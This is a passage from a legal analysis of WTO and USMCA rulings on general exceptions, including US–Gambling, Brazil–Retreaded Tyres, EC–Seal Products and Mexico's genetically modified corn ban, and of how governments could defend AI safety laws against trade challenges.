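The United States pointed out that its statutes contained no numbers and banned a type of activity. It argued that other GATS rules, such as the one against discrimination, were the proper check on bans. The Appellate Body held that Article XVI is concerned with limits on quantity, and that a law forbidding anyone to supply a service online sets a quota of zero for that service. Guidelines that negotiators used in 1993 supported this reading, because they described a nationality requirement for suppliers as "equivalent to zero quota". The panel had also said that the American reading would lead to absurd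 results, because a law stating that "all foreign services are prohibited" would escape Article XVI if it contained no figure.

As a result, a ban can break a market-access promise even if it treats domestic and foreign companies alike, and the complaining government does not have to prove discrimination. The ruling therefore matters for bans on AI services, although it leaves some room for rules about quality. The Appellate Body declined to draw a general line between limits on quantity and rules on quality. A law that admits every supplier who passes a safety test is easier to present as a rule on quality than one that admits nobody.

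### Public morals and public order

Once Antigua had established the breach, the United States had to justify its laws under Article XIV. A law must first fit one of the listed exceptions, which means it must pursue the listed aim and be necessary to achieve it. It must then satisfy the chapeau.

The United States relied mainly on paragraph (a), which covers public morals and public order. The panel defined public morals as a community's or nation's "standards of right and wrong conduct", and public order as the preservation of a society's fundamental interests, as reflected in its law and public policy. It then read congressional reports and testimony on why the United States had adopted the three statutes. The concerns were money laundering, organised crime, fraud, gambling by children and gambling addiction, and the panel found that they fell within "public morals" and/or "public order".

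Antigua objected that the panel had ignored the GATS footnote, which allows the public-order exception only where there is a "sufficiently serious threat". The Appellate Body rejected this in a few lines, reasoning that the panel had quoted the footnote when it defined public order and so did not need to find separately that the threat was serious enough.

This made the footnote much easier to satisfy than its wording suggests. The panel also never separated the American concerns about public morals from those about public order, although the footnote applies only to public order. A government defending an AI law should still prepare evidence of a serious threat, because a different panel might apply the footnote more strictly, and the same evidence will help show that the law is necessary.

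### What "necessary" means

The Appellate Body took its necessity test from *Korea–Beef*, a dispute that ended in 2001. Korea defended its separate retail system for imported beef as a way to stop shops from passing off one kind of beef as another. The Appellate Body held in that case that a "necessary" measure is much closer to being "indispensable" to an aim than to "making a contribution to" it.

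To place a law on this scale, a panel weighs at least three factors:

1. How important is the aim?
2. How much does the law contribute to it?
3. How much does the law restrict trade?

The panel then compares the law with any less restrictive alternative put to it, considering how important the law's aim is. There is no formula for combining the factors, so much depends on the panel's judgement. The standard is objective, so a panel will look at what a legislature said about its own law, but it may also study how the law works and any evidence against it.

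In the gambling case, the first factor clearly favoured the United States. The panel called the interests at stake "vital and important in the highest degree", a phrase from an earlier dispute about asbestos.

On the second factor, the United States submitted evidence connecting online gambling with money laundering, fraud, addiction and betting by children. It had no "concrete evidence" that online gambling was especially vulnerable to organised crime, but its other concerns were enough to sustain the defence. The panel reasoned that because the statutes banned remote gambling outright, they "must contribute" to addressing the problems it causes. It did not measure how far the statutes had reduced any of these harms, and the Appellate Body saw no error in its reasoning.

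That reasoning helps a government defending a ban more than one defending a disclosure duty. Banning a harmful kind of service will usually prevent some of the harm, but it is less obvious that requiring companies to publish a document will.

The third factor weighed against the United States, since the statutes had a "significant restrictive trade impact". But the panel gave this little weight because of the particular risks of online gambling. Bets moved quickly, in large volumes and across borders. Customers were practically anonymous and often alone, and sites were cheap to set up.

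Antigua also complained that the panel had not examined the Antiguan gambling industry. The Appellate Body replied that this was unnecessary, because the United States was concerned about remote gambling from any source, including American sources. By the same reasoning, a government that restricts a risky kind of AI service might not have to prove that each foreign company's product is dangerous.

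### Who must name an alternative

Almost any law has conceivable alternatives, so the burden of proof matters a great deal here. The Appellate Body said that a defending government need not list every less restrictive measure and disprove each one, which would be an "impracticable and, indeed, often impossible burden". The burden instead moves between the two sides:

1. The defending government presents evidence that its law is necessary, using the factors above.
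2. The complaining government may name an alternative that would comply with the agreement.
3. The defending government must then show that this alternative is not reasonably available.

The defending government can answer a proposed alternative by showing that it is merely theoretical because the government is incapable of adopting it, or that it would impose an undue burden, such as prohibitive costs or substantial technical difficulties. It can also show that the alternative would not achieve its chosen level of protection. This last answer is powerful because a government that wants to eliminate a risk does not have to accept a measure that only reduces it.

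A government's own practice can undermine its claim that no milder measure is available. In *Korea–Beef*, the Appellate Body said that a government's use of milder enforcement against the same kind of fraud in similar products suggests that a milder measure may be available for the product in dispute. A country that demanded source code from AI companies but only test results from makers of comparable medical software should expect to have to explain the difference.

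### Why the United States did not have to negotiate first

The panel had decided that the American laws were not necessary. Its only reason was that the United States had, it found, refused Antigua's invitation to discuss ways of dealing with American concerns. In the panel's view, a government had to explore and exhaust all reasonably available alternatives before it could call a restriction necessary, and talks with Antigua might have produced an alternative.

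The Appellate Body reversed this finding. A panel has to compare the law with another measure, and negotiation is only a process with an uncertain result. Talks with Antigua might not have led to an agreement, and an agreement might not have kept children from gambling as effectively as a ban. The Appellate Body also saw no reason why the United States' promise to open its gambling market should affect whether a law was necessary to protect morals.

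*The "Necessary" Connection Between the Duty to Negotiate and Least Restrictive Measures* argues that, under earlier WTO rulings on shrimp and gasoline, a duty to negotiate depends on finding both discrimination and a reasonably available, less restrictive measure. The paper faults the gambling ruling for separating these questions. But the Appellate Body's approach is much more workable for a government facing an urgent risk, because otherwise a trading partner could weaken the defence of any new safety law just by asking for talks.

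The Appellate Body ruled out negotiation as an alternative to the three statutes. Antigua had proposed nothing else that, in the panel's view, dealt with the special risks of remote gambling. The Appellate Body therefore found the statutes necessary.

This result owed a lot to arguments Antigua did not make. Antigua could, for example, have proposed a detailed licensing system with age checks, spending limits and payment audits, and the United States would then have had to explain why that was inadequate. If the US government challenged a foreign AI law, it could draw on the expertise of the companies that build the models and would probably propose a list of alternatives.

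### How horse racing cost the United States the case

The chapeau bans arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination in how a government applies its law, so a law that is necessary for a good purpose can still fail at this step.

The United States argued that it did not discriminate, because its statutes banned remote gambling by anyone. Antigua offered several kinds of evidence against this.

Antigua first named four American companies that took remote bets without having been convicted, and contrasted them with an Antiguan operator that American authorities had prosecuted. The United States said that a prosecution of one of the four was pending. The panel found this evidence inconclusive, which counted against the United States. The Appellate Body reversed that finding because a handful of cases shows little without information on the number of suppliers, the overall pattern of enforcement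 and the reasons for not acting against some companies. A company complaining that a regulator had fined it but not a local rival would face the same difficulty.

Antigua also pointed to video lottery machines in several states and to bookmakers in Nevada, but the panel rejected both examples. The Appellate Body agreed that remote gambling could call for different rules from gambling in person, so the United States did not have to close its casinos to defend a ban on online ones.

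Antigua's last piece of evidence was the Interstate Horseracing Act. As Wohl explains, Congress passed this law in 1978 and amended it in 2000 to cover bets placed over the internet. Its text allows people to bet on horse races in other states by telephone or "other electronic media" if the bets are lawful in both states. The Act seemed to give American companies an online market that was closed to Antiguan ones.

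The United States answered that the Act was a civil statute and could not implicitly repeal criminal laws. The Justice Department maintained that online bets on horses were illegal, but according to Wohl, by 2009 it had never brought a case against a state-licensed company for taking them. The panel was not persuaded that the ban still applied to American companies, and the Appellate Body upheld this part of its ruling.

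Neither body found that the Act allowed American companies to take such bets. The United States lost because it had the burden of proving equal treatment and had left the matter in doubt. It also never argued that, even if the law did treat American companies differently, there was a good reason for this, such as the supervision of racing by state commissions. The Appellate Body therefore did not decide whether such a reason would be enough.

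This part of the case matters for AI laws because legislators often add exemptions late to win a domestic industry's support, and one such exemption can defeat an otherwise sound defence. Later disputes have refined how panels decide whether a difference in treatment is justifiable.

### What Antigua won

The United States could have complied by clarifying that the ban covered online bets on horses. It had until April 2006 to act, but it changed nothing and stated that its existing laws complied. *The WTO Gambling Dispute*, an account from the American Society of International Law, reports that a second panel rejected this position on 30 March 2007 and refused to let the United States argue its defence again.

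Antigua then asked for permission to retaliate by $3.443 billion a year, based on a consultant's estimate of its lost gambling revenue. The United States put the loss at $500,000. Much of the gap came from a legal disagreement over whether to count all online gambling, as Antigua did, or only bets on horses, as the United States did because these were the only reason its defence had failed.

Two of the three arbitrators accepted the American approach. The third thought that they should count the whole market, because the WTO had found the statutes themselves unjustified, and not just the exemption for horse racing. The arbitrators estimated the loss in two ways, which Wohl sets out:

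| Step in the calculation | Based on Antigua's fall in revenue | Based on its fall in employment |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly loss from all online gambling | $304 million | $196 million |
| After allowing for Antigua's shrinking market share | $164 million | $128 million |
| Horse racing only, at 11% of gambling | $18 million | $14 million |
| After allowing for growth in horse-race betting | $23 million | $18 million |

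The arbitrators averaged the last two figures and rounded the result up to $21 million a year. Because the United States had lost on a narrow ground, the award was almost nine-tenths smaller than it would otherwise have been.

Antigua could do little damage by restricting American services, and would have hurt its own economy by trying. The arbitrators therefore let it seek permission to retaliate by suspending protection for American intellectual property, such as films and software. WTO members gave permission in January 2013, but Antigua had not used it by April 2014, according to IP-Watch (2014), a news service on intellectual property policy.

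In May 2007, the United States announced that it would withdraw its commitment on gambling. GATS rules permit this if the withdrawing country negotiates compensation with the members affected. The United States settled with Australia, Canada, the European Union and Japan by promising to keep other markets open, including warehousing and technical testing, but it did not reach a settlement with Antigua.

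In 2017 Antigua's ambassador told the WTO that the country had lost more than $200 million and had rejected an American offer of about $2 million (IP-Watch, 2017). The United States was still refusing to pay in August 2026, according to *U.S. refuses to pay tiny Antigua after losing case over internet gaming* (Wilkinson, 2026).

A large country can evidently keep a law for two decades after losing a case to a small one. Canada and Mexico could not count on keeping their AI laws if they lost a case to the United States, because American tariffs would hurt them far more than Antigua could hurt the United States.

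### Working through an invented case

Norland is an imaginary country where companies adjust customers' gas boilers over the internet. After 60 people suffer carbon monoxide poisoning, Norland bans the practice. Its neighbour Sutland, home to several of these companies, brings a complaint under the GATS.

1. **Is there a breach?** Norland has listed boiler maintenance as an open sector and written "None" under limits on cross-border supply. Its ban sets a quota of zero for remote adjustment. Sutland has established a breach, even though the ban also covers Norland's own companies.

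2. **Does the law pursue a listed aim?** Norland wants to prevent poisoning, so it can rely on the exception for human life and health. It does not need to plead public order, and the footnote does not apply.

3. **Does the law appear necessary?** Protecting life is an aim of the highest importance. Norland's accident records show that 45 of the 60 poisonings followed a remote adjustment, so the ban should prevent many future cases. It shuts foreign companies out of this business completely, which is a heavy cost to trade. A panel would probably still find that Norland had made its initial case.

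4. **Is there a reasonably available alternative?** Sutland proposes allowing remote adjustment only in homes with a sensor that turns off the boiler when it detects carbon monoxide. Norland replies that old boilers cannot take the sensor. This is a poor answer, because Norland could keep the ban for old boilers and lift it for new ones. It would do better to produce tests showing that the sensors often fail, so that Sutland's proposal would leave more people at risk than the ban does. If the tests are convincing, the ban is necessary.

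5. **Does Norland apply the law fairly?** The ban exempts Norland's national gas company, which says that its engineers can reach any home within half an hour. That might be a good reason to treat a company differently, but a Sutland company with engineers just as close cannot get the exemption. Norland would probably lose at this step. It could repair the law by offering the exemption to any company that can reach its customers in half an hour, or by abolishing it.

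## How later defences fared at the WTO

Governments have used the general exceptions to defend heavier taxes on dealings with tax havens, import bans on old tyres and seal fur, and controls on foreign-owned gas pipelines. WTO judges usually accepted the law's aim and sometimes found the law necessary, but almost every defence failed.

Several of these disputes concerned goods, which come under GATT Article XX rather than GATS Article XIV. The two articles share much of their wording, including the chapeau, and the Appellate Body relied on goods cases when it decided the gambling dispute. A CPTPP or USMCA panel would probably also rely on them in a dispute over an AI law.

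### Enforcing another law

Many AI rules, such as duties to report incidents or admit auditors, prevent harm mainly by helping a regulator enforce other rules. A government would probably defend them under paragraph (c) of GATS Article XIV. *Argentina–Financial Services* (2016) shows in detail how that defence works.

Argentina imposed heavier taxes and more paperwork on dealings with financial companies from "non-cooperative" countries, roughly those that did not share tax information with it. Panama complained to the WTO, where a panel found six of the measures necessary to enforce Argentine law. The Appellate Body rejected Panama's appeal against that finding.

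The Appellate Body looked for specific rules in the underlying law. Argentina cited the articles of its income tax law that define who owes the tax and on which earnings. A general aim, such as protecting the tax system, would not have been enough. The measure does not have to guarantee compliance with the underlying law, and the defence needs only one valid underlying law.

If Canada required chatbot companies to report dangerous failures, it should therefore name a rule that the reports help to enforce, such as a ban on chatbots that encourage self-harm. A preamble about trustworthy AI would be a much weaker basis for a defence. An international AI treaty might not help unless Canada had made it part of its own law. In *India–Solar Cells* (2016), India argued that its preference for Indian-made solar equipment helped it meet its climate commitments. The Appellate Body rejected this argument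 because the international agreements India cited were not part of India's domestic legal system, as Rangel recounts in *WTO General Exceptions* (2022), a study for Public Citizen.

Some of Argentina's measures were sections of the same laws they helped to enforce. The panel held that a breach in one section does not make the others unlawful, and it presumed the others were valid until proven otherwise. Panama did not appeal this point, though the Appellate Body warned that a breach in one section could sometimes affect the legality of the rest. Paragraph (c) is therefore more useful than it first appears, because a single AI statute could contain both a safety rule and the reporting duty that enforces it.

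Panama also objected that the measures affected honest transactions as well as fraudulent ones. The Appellate Body agreed with the panel that the authorities could not tell the two apart without checking. This reasoning would help a government that required audits of every large AI developer, because it cannot know in advance which company has a dangerous model.

The panel thought that Argentina's demands for extra information restricted trade only slightly, because they did not shut anyone out of the market. The same reasoning should help defend reporting duties for AI companies, although an audit that delayed a product for months would burden a company far more than a tax form would.

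The Appellate Body criticised the panel for finding only that each measure "contributes to" its aim, because a panel has to assess how much a measure contributes. Canada would need to estimate how many dangerous failures the reports would reveal, or at least explain why the number would be substantial.

Argentina ultimately did not need its defence, because the Appellate Body overturned the finding that Argentina had broken the GATS. The panel had not properly established that the services from the two groups of countries were alike.

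### Evidence about uncertain risks

Experts disagree about how dangerous the most capable AI models are, and the worst harms they fear have not happened. Two WTO cases on trade in goods suggest how a government could still justify a law against such harms.

In *EC–Asbestos* (2001), Canada challenged a French ban on asbestos, a mineral fibre that causes cancer, arguing that France could have allowed its continued use under safety rules. The Appellate Body held that a government may choose its own level of health protection. France had chosen to stop the spread of the risk, and safety rules would not reliably protect builders or people doing repairs at home.

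The Appellate Body held that France did not have to quantify the risk. It also held that a government need not follow majority scientific opinion and may rely in good faith on a minority view if it is "qualified and respected".

A government could use this ruling to defend a law against AI-assisted biological attacks even if most experts thought such attacks unlikely. It would need serious researchers who had studied the danger and could defend their methods. But in the asbestos case, the link to cancer was well established, and the parties mainly argued about exposure and whether safety rules worked. A panel might be less generous to a government that could not show how the harm would happen.

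*Brazil–Retreaded Tyres* (2007) helps in defending laws whose benefits take years to appear. Brazil banned imports of retreaded tyres, worn tyres with a new outer layer, because retreads become waste sooner than new tyres. Mosquitoes that carry dengue breed in the rainwater that collects in tyre dumps, and burning tyres give off toxic smoke. The European Communities, as the EU was then known at the WTO, brought the complaint.

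The Appellate Body did not require Brazil to count the illnesses the ban had already prevented. It recognised that some measures, such as those against climate change, can be evaluated only after time has passed. A government may rely on projections, or on reasoning from tested hypotheses supported by evidence. However, the law's contribution must be "material, not merely marginal or insignificant", especially if it restricts trade as much as an import ban does.

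Suppose Australia required developers to test new models for the ability to carry out cyberattacks. It could not list the attacks the tests had prevented, but it could show that similar tests had found dangerous abilities in earlier models and that the developers had fixed the problem before release.

The European Communities proposed alternatives such as better landfill and incineration. The Appellate Body saw these as complements to the ban, because they dealt with tyres that were already waste. Australia could similarly argue that prosecuting people who misuse AI is no substitute for catching a dangerous model before release.

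### Public order and public morals

A government could defend a law meant to stop AI failures from disrupting banks or the power grid on public-order grounds. The gambling case gave little guidance on how serious the threat must be under the GATS footnote, but a later panel considered that question in *European Union and Its Member States – Certain Measures Relating to the Energy Sector* (2018), usually called *EU–Energy Package*.

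Under EU rules, a foreign-controlled company could be certified to run gas pipelines only if it would not endanger the security of the energy supply. Russia complained to the WTO, and the panel accepted that a secure supply was a matter of public order and that the certification rule was necessary to protect it. Pogoretskyy and Talus (2020) describe the decision as the WTO's first on a member's regulation of natural gas.

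The EU did worse with a similar argument under a GATT exception for products in short supply. It defended its support for new energy infrastructure by citing the danger of future disruptions like the one in January 2009, when Russian gas stopped flowing through Ukraine. The panel replied that the EU had not shown that gas was in short supply at the time, according to Natural Gas World's *WTO Upholds EU on Third Energy Package*. A government that fears a future AI failure should therefore choose an exception that covers threats as well as existing shortages or injuries, as the public order exception appears to do.

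The public morals exception may be even easier to invoke. Rangel found that no government had ever lost a case because its aim fell outside the GATT version of this exception. In *EC–Seal Products* (2014), Canada and Norway challenged an EU ban on seal products, which the EU defended by citing public concern about cruelty to seals. According to the WTO's summary of the case, the Appellate Body agreed that the ban was necessary to protect public morals.

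Canada argued that the EU tolerated similar suffering in slaughterhouses and other kinds of hunting. The Appellate Body replied that governments may set different levels of protection even for similar moral concerns. It also accepted the panel's general assessment of how much the ban helped, without requiring a fixed minimum.

By the same reasoning, a government could ban chatbots that imitate dead relatives without proving that they damage anyone's health and without banning every other product that exploits grief. It would need evidence, such as surveys or parliamentary debates, that its public objects to them. *International Trade Law and Data Ethics* (2021) argues that the GATS exceptions can cover several concerns about AI, including discrimination by algorithms. But it warns that panels would find it hard to judge whether technical rules achieve their aims.

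### How a proposed alternative can defeat a defence

When China joined the WTO in 2001, it promised to open up the right to import goods, but it still reserved imports of many books, films and recordings for selected state-owned companies. These companies also checked the imports for forbidden content. The United States challenged this system in *China – Measures Affecting Trading Rights and Distribution Services* (2009), and China defended it under the public morals exception.

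The United States proposed that Chinese officials review the content themselves, whoever imported it, and did not challenge China's right to censor. When China appealed, USTR (2009) defended this proposal as a reasonably available alternative. The Appellate Body agreed. China objected to the administrative burden, but some change and expense alone do not make an alternative unavailable, and China had not shown how large the burden would be.

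Suppose Mexico let foreign companies sell chatbots only through Mexican distributors that it trusted to screen out illegal content. The United States could propose that a Mexican agency test the chatbots instead. If Mexico replied that it lacked the staff, it would have to show how many experts it needed, what they would cost and why it could not hire them. The argument that it lacks staff may be stronger for AI than it was for films, because few people can evaluate the most capable models and AI companies pay them very well.

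### Exemptions that spoiled good defences

Brazil, the EU and Argentina all persuaded a panel that their laws were necessary, and all then ran into trouble under the chapeau.

Brazil exempted its partners in Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, from its restrictions on retreaded tyres after a Mercosur tribunal had ruled against those restrictions. The Appellate Body held that the tribunal's ruling was not an acceptable reason for treating countries differently, because it had nothing to do with protecting health. The exemption even worked against that aim, "to however small a degree".

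The EU's ban on seal products exempted those from traditional Inuit hunts and from some hunts meant to manage marine resources. According to Conconi and Voon (2015), the Inuit exemption in practice favoured Greenland over Canada and Norway, while the other favoured EU products over imports. The EU said the Inuit exemption was meant to protect vulnerable Inuit communities. The Appellate Body could not reconcile this with the ban's aim, since Inuit hunts can also be cruel. It also thought the EU could have done more to help Canadian Inuit use the exemption.

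The EU's pipeline rule failed at the same stage. It required a security check for companies under foreign control but not for domestic ones, although a domestic company can also depend on a foreign supplier.

The panel objected to Argentina's list of cooperative countries. IDEAs, a network of economists, notes that a country could qualify just by starting negotiations on an agreement to exchange tax information. The panel saw no good reason to trust countries that had not yet shared anything. This objection lost its legal effect when the Appellate Body found no breach.

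A government that let hospitals send patient records only to AI companies in "trusted" countries could repeat Argentina's mistake by listing an ally with weak privacy laws. Rotenberg (2021), in *Privacy Before Trade*, observes that political considerations may influence such decisions and that very few governments publish their criteria. An exemption for small AI developers also needs a reason connected to safety, such as evidence that their models have fewer dangerous abilities, rather than a wish to help start-ups.

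### Two successes in 48 attempts

Rangel counted 48 attempts to use the general exceptions between 1995 and 2021. Only two succeeded.

| Stage of the defence | Defences that reached it | Defences that failed there |
|---|---|---|
| Judges decide whether to consider the exception | 48 | 8 |
| The law pursues a listed aim | 40 | 9 |
| The law is "necessary", or "related to" the aim where the exception requires only that | 31 | 17 |
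| The law satisfies the chapeau | 14 | 12 |

The count includes a defence only if the final ruling found that the law broke a WTO rule. Rangel counted each exception that judges examined separately, so the 48 attempts involve fewer than 48 laws. Brazil's tax rules account for three of the failures and Indonesia's import licences for another three. The shrimp and tuna laws count as failures before they were amended and as the two successes afterwards.

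Public Citizen's earlier counts also found few successes. *Only One of 44 Attempts to Use the GATT Article XX* (2015) reported a single success. *WTO Disputes Summary* (2019) gave both two successes in 48 attempts and 48 failures in 50, but the success rate is about 4% either way. METI, Japan's trade ministry, also concludes that most defences have failed, and tells Japanese companies that foreign restrictions justified on policy grounds are likely to break WTO rules.

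The United States successfully defended two laws, one restricting imports of shrimp from fisheries that endangered sea turtles and the other setting conditions for labelling tuna as dolphin-safe. It defended both under the GATT exception for conserving natural resources, which requires a law to be "related to" its aim rather than "necessary". The CPTPP and USMCA do not apply that exception to digital trade. No defence in the count has succeeded under the exceptions that a government would use to defend an AI law under those treaties.

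The 4% rate can't be taken as an AI law's chance of success, because governments usually bring cases they expect to win. Defendants lose about 91% of all WTO disputes that reach a final ruling, according to Public Citizen. Some of the failed defences were also weak, such as the United States' claim that its tariffs on Chinese goods protected public morals.

The count also leaves out *EC–Asbestos*. The Appellate Body agreed that the French ban met the health exception, but it found that Canada had not proved a breach, so France did not need the exception. Argentina's case is missing too. Rangel writes that the Appellate Body did not assess Argentina's defence, although it reviewed and upheld the panel's findings on necessity.

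Some scholars expected *Brazil–Retreaded Tyres* to make necessity easier to prove. Rangel reports that 40% of defences passed the necessity test before that ruling and 35% afterwards. The comparison shows little, because it includes only five defences from before the ruling, and three of the six that passed afterwards were Indonesia's, in a case where the panel never decided whether the measures were necessary. Rangel assumed for simplicity that they were.

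The services cases are closer to AI and show a different pattern. In the disputes over gambling, pipelines and Argentine taxes, the defending government eventually won on necessity, but a panel found fault under the chapeau in all three. Three cases are a small sample, but they suggest that drafters of AI laws should worry at least as much about uneven treatment as about proving that the law works.

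### Can a government fix the law and keep it?

Some lawyers view the record more favourably, because a government that loses under the chapeau can often remove the discrimination and keep the rest of its law. Chang (2013), in *Environmental Trade Measures, the Shrimp-Turtle Rulings, and the Ordinary Meaning*, reads the 1998 shrimp ruling as allowing countries to defend import bans on environmental grounds as long as they avoid unfair discrimination.

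That dispute went much as Chang's reading suggests. The United States initially lost, partly because it demanded that other countries adopt essentially the same turtle protection programme as its own and did not negotiate with all of them. It then revised its guidelines and held talks with the countries it had neglected. Malaysia challenged the revised measure, arguing that the United States had to conclude an agreement before restricting imports. In 2001 the Appellate Body disagreed, holding that serious, good-faith negotiations were enough.

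The gambling ruling rejected negotiation as an alternative to a law, but the shrimp case shows that negotiating with some countries and not others can count as discrimination. If Canada accepted British safety tests for AI models, it should be ready to discuss the same arrangement with the United States.

The other cases give the optimistic view mixed support:

| Dispute | Why the defence failed | What happened to the law |
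|---|---|---|
| US gambling | Possible exemption for domestic bets on horses | The United States kept it unchanged |
| Brazilian tyres | Exemption for Mercosur | Brazil kept the ban and stopped licensing imports from any country |
| EU seal products | Uneven exemptions | The EU kept the ban and changed the exemptions |
| EU pipelines | Security check only for foreign-controlled companies | The EU appealed, and nobody has decided the appeal |
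| Chinese publications and films | Officials could review the content themselves | China kept its censorship and admitted more foreign films under a 2012 deal |

Brazil and the EU saved their bans. Of the 46 failed defences in Rangel's count, only 12 failed under the chapeau. Another 26 failed earlier, because the law did not pursue a listed aim or was not closely enough connected to it.

A government that fails to show its measure is necessary may have to give up the measure while keeping its aim. China could go on censoring films, but Qin explains in *Pushing the Limits of Global Governance* that full compliance would have meant dismantling a decades-old state import monopoly and restructuring the censorship system. Similarly, if a panel decided that safety tests could replace a licence for AI models, the government could still pursue safety but could no longer withhold permission.

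Removing an exemption can also be difficult. Brazil had to reconcile its WTO obligations with a Mercosur ruling, and the EU's exemption supported Inuit livelihoods. Legislators may have needed an exemption to pass the law. In *The Political Economy of WTO Exceptions* (2022), the law professor Timothy Meyer proposed upholding a law if its main purpose is permitted, even if parts of it serve other interests.

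The trade lawyer Simon Lester worried that laws with mixed motives would achieve less than laws with a single public purpose. In *Tim Meyer Responds on Exceptions and "Mixed Motives"*, Meyer (2021) conceded that this is probably true in some cases, but said a law with a single purpose may have no chance of passing. WTO judges have not adopted Meyer's test, so a panel might not excuse an exemption in an AI law on the grounds that legislators needed it to pass the law.

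### Must other panels follow WTO rulings?

A WTO ruling binds only the governments in the dispute, and panels under other treaties do not have to follow it. But those treaties differ in how far they require panels to consider it.

The CPTPP has the clearest rule on using WTO rulings. A panel interpreting a WTO provision incorporated in the treaty must consider relevant interpretations in adopted WTO reports. That applies to the parts of GATS Article XIV that cover digital trade. The panel may still depart from the WTO's approach if it has good reasons. The duty does not clearly extend to the public policy objective exceptions for data and servers, because these clauses are new rather than incorporated from WTO text. But they borrow the chapeau's language on discrimination, so a panel would probably consult the WTO cases anyway.

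The EU's agreements with Japan and the United Kingdom also require panels to take adopted WTO reports into account. The panel report in *EU–Energy Package* has not been adopted, because the European Union (2018) appealed it on 21 September 2018 and the Appellate Body stopped functioning before ruling. A panel under these agreements may find the report's reasoning on public order persuasive but has no duty to consider it.

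USMCA only requires panels to apply the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation, which are based on a treaty's words, context and purpose. A panel may use WTO rulings as guidance, as the panel in the Mexican corn case did. Those rulings should carry considerable weight on the general exceptions, because the three governments copied provisions that WTO judges had already interpreted.

The United States has long objected to treating Appellate Body reports as precedents. If it relied on them to challenge a Canadian AI law, Canada could point to that objection and ask the panel to give "necessary" a less demanding meaning. The panel would probably still start from the WTO test, since USMCA contains no other definition of the word.

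## Mexico's genetically modified corn ban under USMCA

In December 2024 a USMCA panel ruled that Mexico had broken the agreement by restricting genetically modified corn. The restrictions were a precaution to protect people's health and the country's native corn, but the panel rejected all three USMCA exceptions that Mexico relied on. The ruling is the best available guide to how a USMCA panel might treat a law against an uncertain danger, although some of the rules Mexico broke apply only to food, animals and plants.

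### The decree and the American complaint

On 13 February 2023 Mexico's president, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, issued a decree that immediately banned genetically modified corn in dough and tortillas, which Mexicans eat every day. The decree also told government agencies to phase out modified corn in animal feed and in industrial products for human food, but set no deadline. Mexico's food safety agency first had to study the health risks and whether the country would still have enough food, and it would keep authorising these uses in the meantime.

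Mexico is the largest foreign market for American corn. It bought $4.8 billion worth between January and October 2024, according to USTR's *United States Prevails in USMCA Dispute on Biotech Corn*. The United States held technical talks with Mexico in March 2023 and formal consultations in June, and asked for a panel on 17 August. Canada joined as a third party, and the panel let nine non-governmental groups submit their views. The final report came 16 months after the request, more than twice the time USMCA allows.

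The United States brought most of its claims under Chapter 9, which covers measures to protect human, animal and plant life or health from dangers such as contaminated food and pests. It also claimed that the tortilla ban broke Article 2.11, which forbids restrictions on imports.

Mexico replied that it had not restricted trade, because its imports of modified corn had grown since the decree. The panel considered this irrelevant because Article 2.11 does not require proof of actual trade effects, as Export Compliance Daily's *USMCA Dispute Panel Rules Against Mexico's GMO Corn Decree* (2024) reported. A panel would probably take the same view of the data-flow clause, which forbids restrictions on transfers and does not mention lost sales. Canada could not then defend a ban on sending medical records abroad by showing that American AI companies' Canadian earnings had risen.

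Mexico also argued that the United States could not yet challenge the phase-out, because Chapter 9 covers only measures that a government has "applied". The panel disagreed, holding that "applied" concerns the link between a measure and its health purpose and does not require any particular stage of implementation. The planned phase-out already "sends a powerful signal to the market", which was enough because Chapter 9 covers measures that may affect trade even indirectly.

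This reading goes further than WTO practice. It would be harder to extend to AI laws because USMCA's digital trade chapter applies to measures that "affect" trade by electronic means, not to those that "may" affect it. A government that announced a study of whether to ban AI tutors in 2030 could reasonably argue that it had not yet affected trade.

### Why the missing risk assessment was so costly

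Mexico said it had chosen a "zero risk" level of protection. It cited research on toxins and engineered proteins in modified corn, and on glyphosate, a weedkiller that many modified varieties can survive. It also said Mexicans were especially exposed because they eat so much corn.

The panel accepted that a government may aim for zero risk. But under Chapter 9, a government that does not base its measure on international standards must base it on a risk assessment "as appropriate to the circumstances". Mexico had not relied on such standards, so the panel said it would interpret this duty "with some rigor".

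A risk assessment normally identifies a hazard, describes the harm it can do, and estimates people's exposure to it. Mexico submitted a database of scientific materials, but the panel found that the database listed them "without any analysis of their contents" and did not name the experts who had compiled it. The database also did not discuss the assessments behind the Mexican authorities' earlier approvals of modified corn under the country's own biosafety law.

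The panel found several breaches because Mexico had not done a risk assessment. Without one, the panel saw no evidence that Mexico had based its measures on scientific principles. It also held that Mexico could not have limited the measures to what was necessary, or made them no more trade-restrictive than required, because it had not worked out how large the risk was.

The articles that impose these other duties do not mention risk assessment, so the panel arguably merged obligations that the treaty keeps separate. Its reasoning is weakest on scientific principles, because a measure can have a sound scientific basis without a formal written assessment. It is stronger on necessity, because if Mexico had not estimated the danger from eating tortillas made with modified corn, it could hardly show that a milder measure, such as a limit on toxins, would have been inadequate.

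Export Compliance Daily reported that the panel accepted Mexico's concerns as genuine but recommended that Mexico bring its measures into line with the agreement. The panel did not accuse Mexico of inventing those concerns to protect its farmers.

### The three exceptions Mexico raised

Mexico also wanted to protect its native corn. Corn pollen travels on the wind, so if someone plants imported modified grain, its engineered genes can spread into native varieties nearby. Indigenous and farming communities have grown many of these varieties for generations.

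The panel's main objection was that commercial hybrids that are neither native nor genetically modified also cross with native corn and change it, and Mexico had not restricted them to prevent this. Mexico tried to distinguish this threat from the one posed by genetically modified corn, but the panel found that Mexico had not shown why the difference mattered for preserving native varieties. This objection weakened all three of Mexico's defences.

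For trade in goods, USMCA incorporates the GATT exception for conserving natural resources, which the United States had used successfully to defend its shrimp and tuna laws. Mexico's defence under this exception failed because it had restricted one threat to native corn but not another that the panel considered just as serious.

In its public morals defence, Mexico argued that it was protecting the traditions and livelihoods of Indigenous and farming communities. According to the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy (IATP), the panel rejected this defence partly because it found that Mexico had not shown that modified corn threatened these traditions and livelihoods more than other non-native corn did. IATP, an American group, had submitted written views to the panel in support of Mexico.

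**Indigenous rights.** Mexico also invoked Article 32.5, the exception for legal obligations to Indigenous peoples. The panel accepted that Mexico's legal instruments linked these peoples to native corn, and that Mexico could protect the corn to meet its obligations. But IATP reports that the panel rejected this defence for much the same reason as the natural resources defence.

The last ruling is the most relevant to AI because Article 32.5 applies to the whole agreement, including the digital trade chapter. The exception covers measures that a government "deems necessary", but the panel's decision shows that this discretion has limits. If Canada required American AI companies to keep a First Nation's health records in Canada but let Canadian companies send the same records abroad, the exception would probably not protect that requirement.

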